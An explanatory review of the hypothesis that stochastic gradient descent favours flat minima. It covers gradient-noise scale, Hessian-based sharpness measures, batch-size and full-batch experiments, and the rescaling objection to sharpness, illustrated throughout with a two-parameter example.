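# Does stochastic gradient descent favour flat minima? The hypothesis, its proposed mechanisms and the evidence

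## What does it mean to say that SGD favours flat minima?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic algorithm for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output, in many small steps, each computed from a small random batch of training examples. A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit the training data equally well, but some may generalise better than others, meaning that they perform better on examples not used in training. The flat-minima hypothesis is a proposed explanation for why the settings that SGD finds tend to generalise. Under this hypothesis, SGD ends up at settings where the error changes only slowly as the parameters change, and networks with such settings do better on new data.

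The idea dates from the 1990s and is still disputed. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) counts flatness among the most common explanations of generalisation but calls the intuition behind it "rather questionable". The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) views SGD's preference for flatness more favourably, but still describes the link to generalisation as a heuristic.

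### Training, batches and gradient noise

Suppose there are n training examples, and write ℓᵢ(θ) for the error on example i when the network has parameters θ. The training loss is the average of these errors:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(θ)

The gradient ∇L(θ) collects the derivatives of L with respect to every parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Full-batch gradient descent (GD) repeatedly steps the opposite way:

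θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η, or step size, multiplies the gradient in each update. One GD step needs a pass through all n examples, which is slow when n is large. SGD instead averages the gradients of B randomly drawn examples, where B is the batch size:

θ ← θ − η · (1/B) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(θ), summed over the batch

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 as the usual range for B.

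The gradient on a batch equals the full gradient on average but can differ from it in any single step. The difference, batch gradient minus full gradient, is called gradient noise. Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, write each SGD step as a GD step perturbed by this noise scaled by η. The noise has covariance (1/B − 1/n)K, where K is the covariance matrix of the individual examples' gradients. This is zero when the batch is the full dataset (B = n) and close to K/B when the batch is a small part of it.

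One step of SGD adds a random displacement with covariance of about η²K/B. The number of steps needed to travel a fixed distance downhill is proportional to 1/η, so the accumulated covariance is proportional to (η²/B) · (1/η) = η/B, a ratio called the noise scale. Multiplying the learning rate and the batch size by the same factor should therefore leave SGD's behaviour roughly unchanged. Jastrzębski and colleagues tested this with VGG11, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. A run with η = 0.001 and B = 128 and a run with η = 0.005 and B = 640 gave closely matching learning curves.

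This first approximation treats separate steps as a continuous random motion, which becomes doubtful as η grows. It also doesn't describe K, which varies from place to place. At interpolation, where the network fits every example exactly, every example's gradient is zero, so K is zero and the noise vanishes whatever η and B are. Luo and Wang (2020) compared published formulas with numerical experiments in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?* and concluded that the simple relation between η/B and the minima SGD finds may fail outside a special case. In general, the curvature of the loss also matters.

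### Curvature and sharpness

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of L. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so H determines how the loss rises nearby. For a small displacement δ,

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ½ δᵀHδ

The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along mutually perpendicular directions. Moving a distance r from the minimum in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about ½λr². A minimum is flat if these curvatures are small and sharp if at least some of them are large. A network with a million parameters has a million eigenvalues, so comparing two minima requires summarising them in a single number.

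The most common measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and "sharpness" with no further label means that. Another is the trace, the sum of all the eigenvalues. Xu and colleagues note that for a minimum with d parameters, the largest eigenvalue lies between trace/d and the trace. With a million parameters, the upper bound is a million times the lower, so the two measures can rank minima differently.

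Keskar and colleagues found that eigenvalues took too much computation for large networks, so they measured the worst-case rise in loss near the minimum instead. They use an optimiser to search for the highest loss in a small box around the minimum, where each parameter w can move by up to ε(|w| + 1), with ε = 0.001 or 0.0005. They define sharpness as the rise in loss as a percentage of one plus the loss at the minimum. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) relates this measure to the Hessian. If a ball of radius ε replaces the box, the relative rise is, to second order, λε²/(2(1 + L)), where λ is the largest eigenvalue and L is the loss at the minimum. So the worst-case measure and the largest eigenvalue mostly track each other when the neighbourhood is small. All of these measures depend on how the network is parameterised, a problem that Dinh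 and colleagues made famous.

### A two-parameter example

The smallest network with both flat and sharp minima has two parameters, a and b, and multiplies its input by a and then by b. Train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1. The loss is

L = ½(ab − 1)²

The loss ½(ab − 1)² is zero wherever ab = 1, so its minima form a curve in the plane. Its second derivatives are b² with respect to a, a² with respect to b, and 2ab − 1 with respect to both. On the curve the mixed derivative equals 1, so the Hessian has trace a² + b² and determinant a²b² − 1 = 0. Its eigenvalues are therefore a² + b² and zero. The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss does not change. *Large Learning Rate Tames Homogeneity* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves the corresponding result when a and b are vectors, and calls minima with a and b of similar size "balanced".

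| Minimum (a, b) | Sharpness a² + b² | Highest loss within distance 0.1 | Output for input 1 after adding 0.05 to b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.011 | 1.05 |
| (2, 0.5) | 4.25 | 0.022 | 1.10 |
| (10, 0.1) | about 100 | 0.50 | 1.50 |

A minimum is sharper when a and b differ more in size. At (10, 0.1), for example, the large a magnifies any error in b. The flattest minima are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), because a² + b² is never less than 2ab. Sharpness has no upper limit, since a can be arbitrarily large if b shrinks to match.

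With only one training example, every batch is the whole data set, so SGD on this loss is the same as GD. Any gradient noise has to be introduced deliberately, for instance by adding a random error to the target at each step.

### Why there is a set of minima to choose from

Real networks also have connected sets of minima like this curve, but with far more dimensions. Fitting one example exactly imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation normally removes one dimension of freedom. With p parameters and n examples, p − n dimensions remain, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 in the two-parameter example. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proved a version of this for networks with smooth activation functions and squared error. After at most an arbitrarily small change to the data, the zero-loss settings, if there are any, form a smooth surface of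 dimension p − n. Cooper also showed that, under a mild condition on how the equations' solution sets cross, the Hessian on this surface has n positive eigenvalues and p − n zeros. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 examples, each with a single number as its target, would have a surface of minima with 950,000 dimensions.

Minima need not be separate valleys with ridges between them, although some accounts of SGD picture it jumping out of a sharp valley into a flat one. In the example, one can slide from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1) while the loss stays at zero. Huang and Deng report something similar for large networks, where researchers have repeatedly found curved paths of nearly constant low loss between solutions from separate training runs. SGD could then favour flatness by drifting slowly along one connected set of minima, without crossing a ridge.

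The training loss is equal at every point of the set, so it does not distinguish the best one. The choice still matters because two settings that agree on every training example may give different predictions on other inputs, as *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026) points out. In practice, the starting point and the optimiser together determine which point training reaches.

Grosse's university lecture *Implicit Regularization and Bayesian Inference* (2022) gives the standard vocabulary. Regularisation is explicit when the training objective includes an added penalty on the parameters, typically for complexity or sensitivity. It is implicit when the training dynamics lead to some minima rather than others. Implicit regularisation need not involve noise or flatness. For example, when GD trains a linear classifier with a logistic loss on separable classes, it converges in direction to the boundary with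 the widest margin, a result that *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites as a model case. The flat-minima hypothesis is that SGD's implicit regularisation consists of a preference for flat minima.

### What "favours" has to mean

Whether sharpness rises or falls during a training run depends on where the run began, so a fall in sharpness does not show that SGD favours flat minima. In the two-parameter example, suppose GD starts at (0.1, 0.1), where the largest eigenvalue is 0.99. With a small step, it moves up the diagonal to (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2. The sharpness roughly doubles even though GD has reached the flattest minimum.

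Xu and colleagues divide the sharpness of the final minimum into two parts. One part is unavoidable, because any setting that fits the data with a given architecture must have at least that much sharpness. The rest, the excess, is due to the choice among minima. In the example the unavoidable part is 2, so a run that ends at (10, 0.1) has an excess of about 98. A preference for flat minima is a tendency towards small excess. Nobody knows the unavoidable part for a real network, so experimenters compare SGD with GD from the same starting point, or compare SGD runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. These comparisons can show that one procedure ends at a flatter minimum than another, but not whether either is close to the flattest minimum.

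### Where the idea came from

In *Flat Minima* (1997), Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of parameter space in which the error stays roughly constant. They argue for seeking flat minima using the principle of minimum description length, which favours the model that takes the fewest bits to write down, because a simple model is less likely to have absorbed accidents of its training data. Writing down a network means writing down its parameters, and a parameter that can shift by ±Δ without harm needs only about −log₂ Δ bits, up to a constant. A flat minimum therefore corresponds to a simple network, since its parameters can be written down less precisely.

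*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, an earlier conference paper by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, spells out the procedure. Around each acceptable setting they place a box whose sides are the tolerances of the parameters. Their algorithm looks for a large box by minimising the training error plus a penalty, the sum of −log Δ over all parameters, where Δ is a parameter's tolerance. In one test they trained ten pairs of networks on 200 noisy points, where only one of the two inputs mattered and the best possible error rate was 9.27%. Conventional training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that limit, and flat minimum search gave rates at most 0.25 points above it. The penalty also switched off unneeded hidden units and the useless input, so the test cannot separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network.

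Hochreiter and Schmidhuber used an explicit penalty to find flat minima. They did not claim that ordinary gradient training finds them by itself, and in their work it was the method that overfitted. Their measure of flatness is a volume, which can disagree with the largest eigenvalue. In the two-parameter example, b needs ten times as much precision at (10, 0.1) as at (1, 1), but a needs only a tenth as much. The extra bits for b equal the bits saved on a, so every minimum on the curve has the same description length under their formula.

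### Three claims in one

The connection between SGD and flat minima became prominent with the experiments of Keskar and colleagues on small and large batches. Their abstract combines three claims that many later discussions also treat as one. The first is that batch size affects the sharpness of the minimum that training reaches, which Jastrzębski and colleagues extended to the learning rate. The second is that gradient noise causes this effect. The third is that the resulting networks do well on new data because their minima are flat. Each claim can be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

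If raising η leads to a flatter minimum, this supports the claim about settings but leaves the cause open, because a larger η both strengthens the noise and lengthens every step, and longer steps may be enough. Wang and colleagues proved that they are enough in the two-parameter example and its vector version, using full-batch GD, which has no noise. From almost any starting point near (10, 0.1), GD with η = 0.038 converges to a minimum with sharpness of at most 2/η, or about 53, even though there is a minimum with sharpness 100 right beside the starting point. Changing the batch size also leaves the cause unclear if the number of passes through the data stays fixed, because larger batches then mean fewer updates. Grosse takes this confound from earlier work on large-batch training. Noise could also affect which minimum SGD selects without favouring flatness itself. In the model that Xu and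 colleagues solve, SGD selects minima where the gradient fluctuates least, and under some kinds of label noise these are sharp.

A result about which minima SGD reaches also does not establish anything about generalisation. The minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, in which the output equals the input, so they have the same error on every test example, although their sharpness is 2 and 100 respectively. A correlation between flatness and test performance across real networks is more informative than this toy case, but it has rival explanations. Grosse points out that the Hessian is mathematically tied to several other matrices, any of which might explain the correlation. One possibility Grosse suggests is that low curvature may go with outputs that are less sensitive to small changes in the input. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* adds that sharpness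 is confounded with the step size and need not track test error across settings. To support the claim about generalisation, an experiment has to change the flatness of the solution while holding these other factors fixed.

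## Do small batches lead to flatter minima, and is gradient noise the cause?

Keskar and colleagues compared small and large batches on six classification networks. Two were fully connected, F1 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and F2 for speech sounds (TIMIT). The other four were convolutional, the standard design for images, with a shallow and a deep network for CIFAR-10 (C1 and C2) and the same pair for CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes (C3 and C4). The small batch had 256 examples, and the large batch had 10% of the training set, or 5,000 images for CIFAR and about 72,000 examples for TIMIT. They trained each network from five random starting points at each batch size, until the loss stopped improving.

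| Network | Data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205 |
| F2 | TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 311 |
| C1 | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2 | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925 |
| C3 | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4 | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

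Sharpness here is the worst-case rise in loss within a small box (ε = 0.001) around the minimum. If we take the loss at the minimum as roughly zero, the loss for C1 could rise by about 7 inside the box around a large-batch minimum and by about 0.3 around a small-batch one. Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had also fit the data.

Finding the highest loss in a box with millions of dimensions is hard, and Keskar and colleagues only approximated it. As a check, they repeated the search in random 100-dimensional slices of the parameter space. The sharpness values were smaller, but the gap remained. For network C1, sharpness was 2.18 with small batches and 137 with large ones. Around the large-batch minima, the loss rose steeply in only about 5% of the dimensions.

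A larger difference in sharpness did not always come with a larger difference in accuracy. F1's large-batch minima were 167 times as sharp as its small-batch minima, and their accuracy was 0.2 percentage points lower. C4's large-batch minima were 33 times as sharp, and their accuracy was 5.3 points lower.

Keskar and colleagues used a warm-start experiment to test when in training the batch size matters. They trained a network with the small batch for 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data), saved it after each epoch, and trained each saved copy for another 100 epochs with the large batch. Copies from the first few epochs still ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter minima with better test accuracy. Whether large-batch training ends at a sharp minimum therefore depends on where it starts. Keskar and colleagues concluded that noise pushes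 the network out of the basins of sharp minima early in training, and they noted that small-batch runs ended three to ten times as far from their starting points as large-batch runs did. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar exploratory phase, which lasts longer when the noise is stronger.

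### Other explanations of the sharpness gap

These runs differed in the number of updates as well as in noise. On CIFAR, an epoch takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and 10 with batches of 5,000. In the main comparison, training until the loss stops improving partly makes up for this difference. But the warm-start experiment counted epochs, so its early phase may have had an effect because it included many updates, not because those updates were noisy.

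The main runs also used Adam, not plain SGD, for both batch sizes. Adam is an optimiser that divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of that parameter's recent gradients. Gradient noise increases this divisor, so a smaller batch changes the length of the steps as well as their randomness, and the simple η/B account does not apply. However, Keskar and colleagues report that large-batch runs with plain SGD and two other optimisers gave similar results.

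All six networks minimised cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. With two classes, the curvature of this loss with respect to the network's output score is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 at p = 0.9 and 0.001 at p = 0.999. A network that already classifies every training example correctly can therefore reach a much flatter point just by growing more confident in the same classifications. If the small-batch runs ended with greater confidence, that may account for some of their flatness.

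Keskar and colleagues partly answered this by plotting sharpness against loss over the course of training, for one run each of F2 and C1. At high loss the two batch sizes were about equally sharp. As the loss fell, sharpness rose quickly in the large-batch run, while in the small-batch run it stayed level and then declined. At the same low loss the large-batch network was sharper, so confidence can't account for the whole gap in these two cases, though it might well account for the late decline in the small-batch run.

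### The ratio of learning rate to batch size

Jastrzębski and colleagues used SGD itself and varied both the learning rate η, from 0.005 to 0.1, and the batch size B, from 25 to 1,000. They trained four-layer networks for 300 epochs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and kept those that classified about 100% of the training pictures correctly. As η/B rose, the Hessian's largest eigenvalue and Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues) fell, and accuracy on held-out pictures rose. Runs with the same ratio reached similar accuracy even when their learning rates and batch sizes differed.

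They found the same association when some of the training labels were wrong. On MNIST with 25% or 50% of the labels replaced at random, networks trained with a higher η/B generalised better after fitting the false labels, and the correlation between η/B and the Hessian norm was −0.58.

Their comparison of training schedules comes closer to isolating the effect of noise. They trained VGG11 on CIFAR-10 while alternating the learning rate between two values, one five times the other. In a separate schedule, they alternated the batch size in the same way and kept the learning rate fixed.

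| Schedule | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2% |
| Switching learning rate | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
| Switching batch size | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2% |

The training losses are almost equal, so confidence is an unlikely explanation. Switching the batch size changes the noise without changing the step size, and it reduced sharpness at least as much as switching the learning rate did. The comparison is imperfect because Jastrzębski and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each schedule and measured sharpness at the point of best validation accuracy.

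Their theory is less convincing than their experiments. They assume that the loss near a minimum is a quadratic bowl with zero loss at the bottom, and that the covariance of the examples' gradients equals the Hessian. In a direction with curvature λ, the gradient then pulls the parameters back in proportion to λ, and the noise pushes them out with a variance that is also proportional to λ. The two effects balance, so SGD spreads out equally in every direction, with variance η/(2B). A displacement z costs ½λz² in loss, and summing over directions gives an average loss of

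E[L] = (η/4B) · Tr(H)

If two runs settle at the same average loss, the one with the larger η/B must be at a minimum with a smaller Hessian trace. But the formula applies to SGD around a given minimum, where a larger η/B only raises the loss, and the derivation does not explain how SGD reached a flatter one. Its assumptions are also inconsistent, because at zero loss the gradient covariance vanishes and cannot equal a nonzero Hessian.

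The ratio η/B stops being a reliable guide when η and B are both large. Jastrzębski and colleagues kept the ratio fixed by setting η = 0.1β and B = 50β, then raised β. The learning curves matched at first but separated as β grew, and the mismatch was worse with a smaller training set. They had expected this because large steps approximate continuous motion poorly and the usual statistics of random samples fail once a batch is a sizeable part of the data.

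### Batch-size studies of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies that measure sharpness agree that it is lower with smaller batches. In *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026) start from an earlier observation that sharpness settles at a lower level during training under SGD than under full-batch GD, and that the gap widens as the batch shrinks. They derive a formula in which the gap is proportional to the variance of the gradient noise along the sharpest direction, so it disappears when the batch is the whole data set. They trained several kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes and step sizes, and report that the measured gaps agreed with the formula.

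*Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a simple two-layer model. Smaller batches and larger steps limit the rise in sharpness under SGD, while the step size makes little difference under full-batch GD. The theorem covers only the change in a single step, so it does not fully prove that SGD ends up flatter.

*Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports very large differences. Its main measure of sharpness accounts for how strongly the network's predictions respond to each parameter, but ordinary sharpness changed in proportion to it. On MNIST with η = 0.01, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised sharpness from about 388 to 71,656 and lowered test accuracy from 98.5% to 97.7%. The paper presents this as confirming a law in which sharpness is proportional to B/η. However,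 the law predicts a 16-fold rise and the observed rise was 185-fold, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the formula.

In the same study, sharpness also rose with batch size on CIFAR-10, but accuracy did not fall steadily: it was 77.3% with batches of 32, 80.3% with 128 and 76.6% with 512. The paper's explanation is that training with the smallest batch had not converged after 30 epochs. That is plausible, but it also shows how much a fixed number of epochs can distort these comparisons.

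*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) measured flatness as the volume of the low-loss region around a minimum and ran its batch-size experiment from 50 random starting points. Larger batches led to smaller volumes and lower test accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues would expect. Across the paper's experiments, the link between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the problem and the amount of training data.

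### Closing the accuracy gap with large batches

A smaller batch usually comes with more updates and a different best learning rate, so several groups tried to improve large-batch training by adjusting these. Most measured only accuracy, but large-batch training can reach good accuracy and still end at sharp minima. When Keskar and colleagues trained C2 on randomly shifted, rotated and mirrored copies of the pictures, the large batch reached 90.3% accuracy against 89.8% for the small one, yet its minima still had a sharpness of 469. Accuracy may also fall with batch size for reasons unrelated to sharpness. For instance, Oyedotun, Papadopoulos and Aouada (2022), in *A New Perspective for Understanding Generalization Gap of Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the drop to hidden units whose outputs become nearly redundant.

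Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, compared batches of 4,096 with batches of 128 or 256. On CIFAR-10, an image network called ResNet44 reached 92.83% with the small batch and 86.10% with the large one. They then made three changes, one on top of another:

- They multiplied the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the batch sizes, here √32 or about 5.7. Accuracy rose to 89.30%.
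- They changed batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each unit's output by its mean and spread over the batch. Computing these over groups of 128 within the large batch raised accuracy to 90.50%.
- They trained for 32 times as many epochs, so that both batch sizes had the same number of updates. Accuracy reached 93.07%, slightly above the small-batch figure.

The pattern was similar on the five other pairs of network and data set in the same table. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that the accuracy gap comes from too few updates and that large batches have no inherent flaw.

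*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) seems at first to contradict this. Goyal and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs, and raised the batch size from 256 to 8,192 without adding epochs. The large-batch runs made 32 times fewer updates and lost no accuracy. They multiplied the learning rate by the same factor as the batch size, because k small steps add up to about one step k times as long if the gradient barely changes between them. The gradient changes fast early in training, so they raised the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs, a procedure known as warm-up. With these changes, the small-batch and large-batch training curves nearly coincided, and Goyal and colleagues attributed the accuracy usually lost with large batches to optimisation difficulties. Accuracy still fell rapidly when batches exceeded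 about 8,000 images. Akiba and Suzuki (2017), in *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD*, raised that limit to about 32,000, at a comparable accuracy of 74.9%, with a different warm-up and other changes.

Neither result is evidence against gradient noise as the cause, because both methods preserve it. Hoffer and colleagues multiplied η by √32 and B by 32, which left η²/B unchanged, and so also the strength of the random part of each step. They also kept the number of steps the same. Goyal and colleagues kept η/B and the number of epochs the same. To a first approximation, the accumulated noise was therefore equal in the small-batch and large-batch runs of both studies. The studies show that a small batch is unnecessary if other settings compensate for a larger one.

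### A benefit of small batches under careful tuning

A stronger test needs batches so large that raising the learning rate can't compensate for them. On a quadratic loss, GD diverges once η exceeds 2/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, so η cannot keep growing with B. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found this limit when training a Wide-ResNet image network on CIFAR-10. The best learning rate for plain SGD was proportional to the batch size up to about 512 and constant beyond it. They call training with batches below this size noise-dominated and training with larger batches curvature-dominated.

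Smith and colleagues were responding to the large survey *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). By their summary, it attributes much of the advantage of small batches to poorly tuned learning rates, or to comparisons that allow small batches more updates. They therefore gave every batch size the same 9,765 updates and searched for the best learning rate for each. They used SGD with momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to every step. The learning rates below include the effect of momentum, and the last column is calculated from the others.

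| Batch size | Test accuracy | Final training loss | Best learning rate | η/B, in thousandths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 93.5% | 0.232 | 4 | 15.6 |
| 512 | 94.2% | 0.171 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 1,024 | 94.5% | 0.107 | 8 | 7.8 |
| 2,048 | 94.9% | 0.058 | 8 | 3.9 |
| 4,096 | 94.7% | 0.025 | 16 | 3.9 |
| 8,192 | 94.6% | 0.017 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 16,384 | 92.5% | 0.019 | 32 | 2.0 |
| 32,768 | 89.9% | 0.039 | 32 | 1.0 |

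When the batch size rose from 2,048 to 16,384, the training loss fell to a third of its value while test accuracy dropped by 2.4 points. Slow optimisation cannot explain the drop, because the largest batches fitted the training data better. Batch normalisation cannot explain it either, because Smith and colleagues always computed it over groups of 64.

They take the result as confirming that gradient noise helps generalisation. But in the table's last column, the lowest noise scale belongs to the batch of 8,192, which came within 0.3 points of the best accuracy, while the batch of 16,384 had four times that noise scale and did much worse. The experiment is stronger evidence that very large batches reduce accuracy than that η/B is the cause.

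Smith and colleagues also fixed the batch size at 64 and varied the length of training. When they increased it from 50 to 6,400 epochs, the learning rate that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy fell by a factor of only 2. Longer training therefore did not replace the benefit of a high learning rate. They attribute this benefit to an optimal noise scale early in training, which is consistent with a Bayesian argument by Smith and Le for an optimal batch size. However, at a fixed batch size, a higher learning rate increases both the noise and the step length, so this experiment does not separate their effects. Smith and colleagues limit their conclusions to the schedule and architectures they tried, and allow that schedules designed with enough computing power might behave differently.

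### Full-batch training that matches SGD

If gradient noise were necessary for good generalisation, full-batch GD could never do as well as SGD. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) looked for a counterexample by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changing the full-batch procedure one piece at a time.

| Training procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy |
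|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, otherwise as for SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer training and gentler warm-up | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Clipping, learning rate doubled | 3,000 | 93.75% |
| Clipping, doubled rate and penalty over blocks of 128 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Clipping, doubled rate and penalty over blocks of 32 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

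Gradient clipping shortens any gradient above a set length, which limits how far one update can move the parameters. Longer training and clipping together closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap between full-batch GD and SGD, so most of the gap was an optimisation problem.

An explicit penalty closed the rest of the accuracy gap with SGD. Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks and added to the loss η/4 times the average squared length of the blocks' gradients. The term comes from an analysis of the average path of SGD with finite steps, and it favours parameters where each block's gradient is small. At the doubled learning rate, accuracy was 93.75% without the penalty and 95.68% with it. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD made no significant difference (95.81%), as one would expect if SGD already has this bias.

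These runs still used random crops and mirror images of the training pictures, so Geiping and colleagues removed that randomness too. With unaltered pictures, full-batch training with the penalty reached 89.17%, against 84.32% for SGD with its usual settings and 90.07% for SGD with a retuned learning rate. With ten altered copies of each picture, drawn once and then kept fixed, full-batch training reached 95.11% and SGD reached 95.20%. Random sampling is therefore not necessary for good generalisation on this task. However, the penalty is a deterministic substitute for one effect of mini-batch noise, and it still depends on how gradients differ between subsets of the data.

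It is less certain whether full-batch training also reached equally flat minima. Geiping and colleagues plotted the loss along a random direction through each solution. The curve was noticeably sharper for default full-batch GD than for SGD, but resembled SGD's after clipping and the penalty were added. However, the curvature along a random direction is on average the trace divided by the number of parameters, which can be small even when the largest eigenvalue is large, if only a few directions are steep. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) found such a case in CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. Its loss was almost flat in generic directions but sharply curved along the gradient of the full training set.

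The same caution applies to experiments in which full-batch GD fails. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) includes a full-batch control that neither reached flat minima nor generalised, and infers that noise is at least necessary for effective optimisation in the architectures it tested. Geiping and colleagues' unmodified full-batch run also failed, but training longer with gradient clipping made up most of the shortfall without any noise. The 2026 paper acknowledges that its experiments do not establish causation and that a third factor might produce both flatness and good generalisation.

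### Adding and removing noise

Adding noise to large-batch training is a direct test of whether noise is sufficient. Hoffer and colleagues did this as an alternative to raising the learning rate. They multiplied each example's gradient by a random number with mean 1, choosing its variance so that a large-batch step had the same noise covariance as a small-batch step. This left the average step no longer than before, yet it performed about as well as the higher learning rate. The result is evidence that noise improves accuracy in some way other than by lengthening steps, but it doesn't show that noise leads to flatter minima. Most of the remaining accuracy gap between large and small batches closed only with more updates.

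Other kinds of noise gave mixed results. Hoffer and colleagues found that neither random label errors nor dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the gap. They note that both change the shape of the noise covariance as well as its size. Geiping and colleagues found that adding simple random noise to full-batch gradients lowered accuracy from 75.42% to 61.41%, while multiplicative noise raised it to 79.25%. Both runs had only 300 updates, too few for full-batch GD to train properly, so they are a weak test of what noise could do in a well-tuned run.

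More noise is not always better, either. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* adapted CLIP to new tasks using a few examples per class, and compared full batches, half batches, quarter batches, and full batches with added noise of equal strength in every direction. On Oxford-Pets, a dataset of cat and dog photographs, full batches without added noise performed best.

In the model that Xu and colleagues solve, switching from SGD to full-batch GD partway through training stops the drift along the set of minima, which shows that noise causes the drift. In that experiment, the drift was towards sharper minima.

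## Can flatness be measured without depending on how a network is parameterised?

In the two-parameter example, the minima (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, but their sharpness is 2 and 100 respectively. Dinh and colleagues showed that ordinary deep networks also have minima that compute the same function but differ in sharpness, and that this undermines most definitions of flatness. Later researchers have tried, with partial success, to design measures that give the same value for all such equivalent minima.

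### The rescaling objection

Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z), so multiplying the weights of one layer by c and dividing those of the next layer by c does not change the network's output on any input.

The curvature does change. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of the two layers. Then

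H(cθ₁, θ₂/c) = D · H(θ₁, θ₂) · D

where D is a diagonal matrix with 1/c for every weight in θ₁ and c for every weight in θ₂. Second derivatives within the first layer shrink by a factor of c², those within the second layer grow by c², and the mixed ones stay the same. In the example, going from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) means c = 10:

| Minimum | Second derivative in a | Mixed | Second derivative in b | Largest eigenvalue |
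|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0.01 | 1 | 100 | 100.01 |

There is no limit to c, so every minimum with a nonzero Hessian has equivalents that are as sharp as one likes. The trace of the Hessian can also be made arbitrarily large. In deeper networks, rescaling several layers can make many eigenvalues large at once.

The worst-case rise in loss within a fixed distance has the same weakness. If one shrinks a layer until its weights are as small as that distance, the neighbourhood includes a point where the whole layer is zero and the network's output no longer depends on its input. At (10, 0.1), lowering b by 0.1 makes it zero. The box that Keskar and colleagues used reduces the problem because it lets larger weights move further. With ε = 0.001, the rise in loss at (10, 0.1) is about 9 times that at (1, 1), whereas the largest eigenvalue is 50 times as large.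 But the box also lets every weight move by at least ε, so the ratio between the rises in loss still grows without limit as c increases.

Volume has the opposite problem, since it fails to distinguish between minima. Around the curve ab = 1, the low-loss region is a strip whose width shrinks in proportion to 1/a as a grows, but the strip is infinitely long and its area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for minima of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, as long as neither layer's weights are all zero, so all such minima are equally flat by this measure.

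They also consider changing the coordinates. For positive a and b, we could train u = ln a and v = ln b instead. The loss becomes ½(eᵘ⁺ᵛ − 1)², and its sharpness is 2 at every minimum. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, distinguish this change, which gives the same point a new description, from rescaling, which moves between two points in one parameter space.

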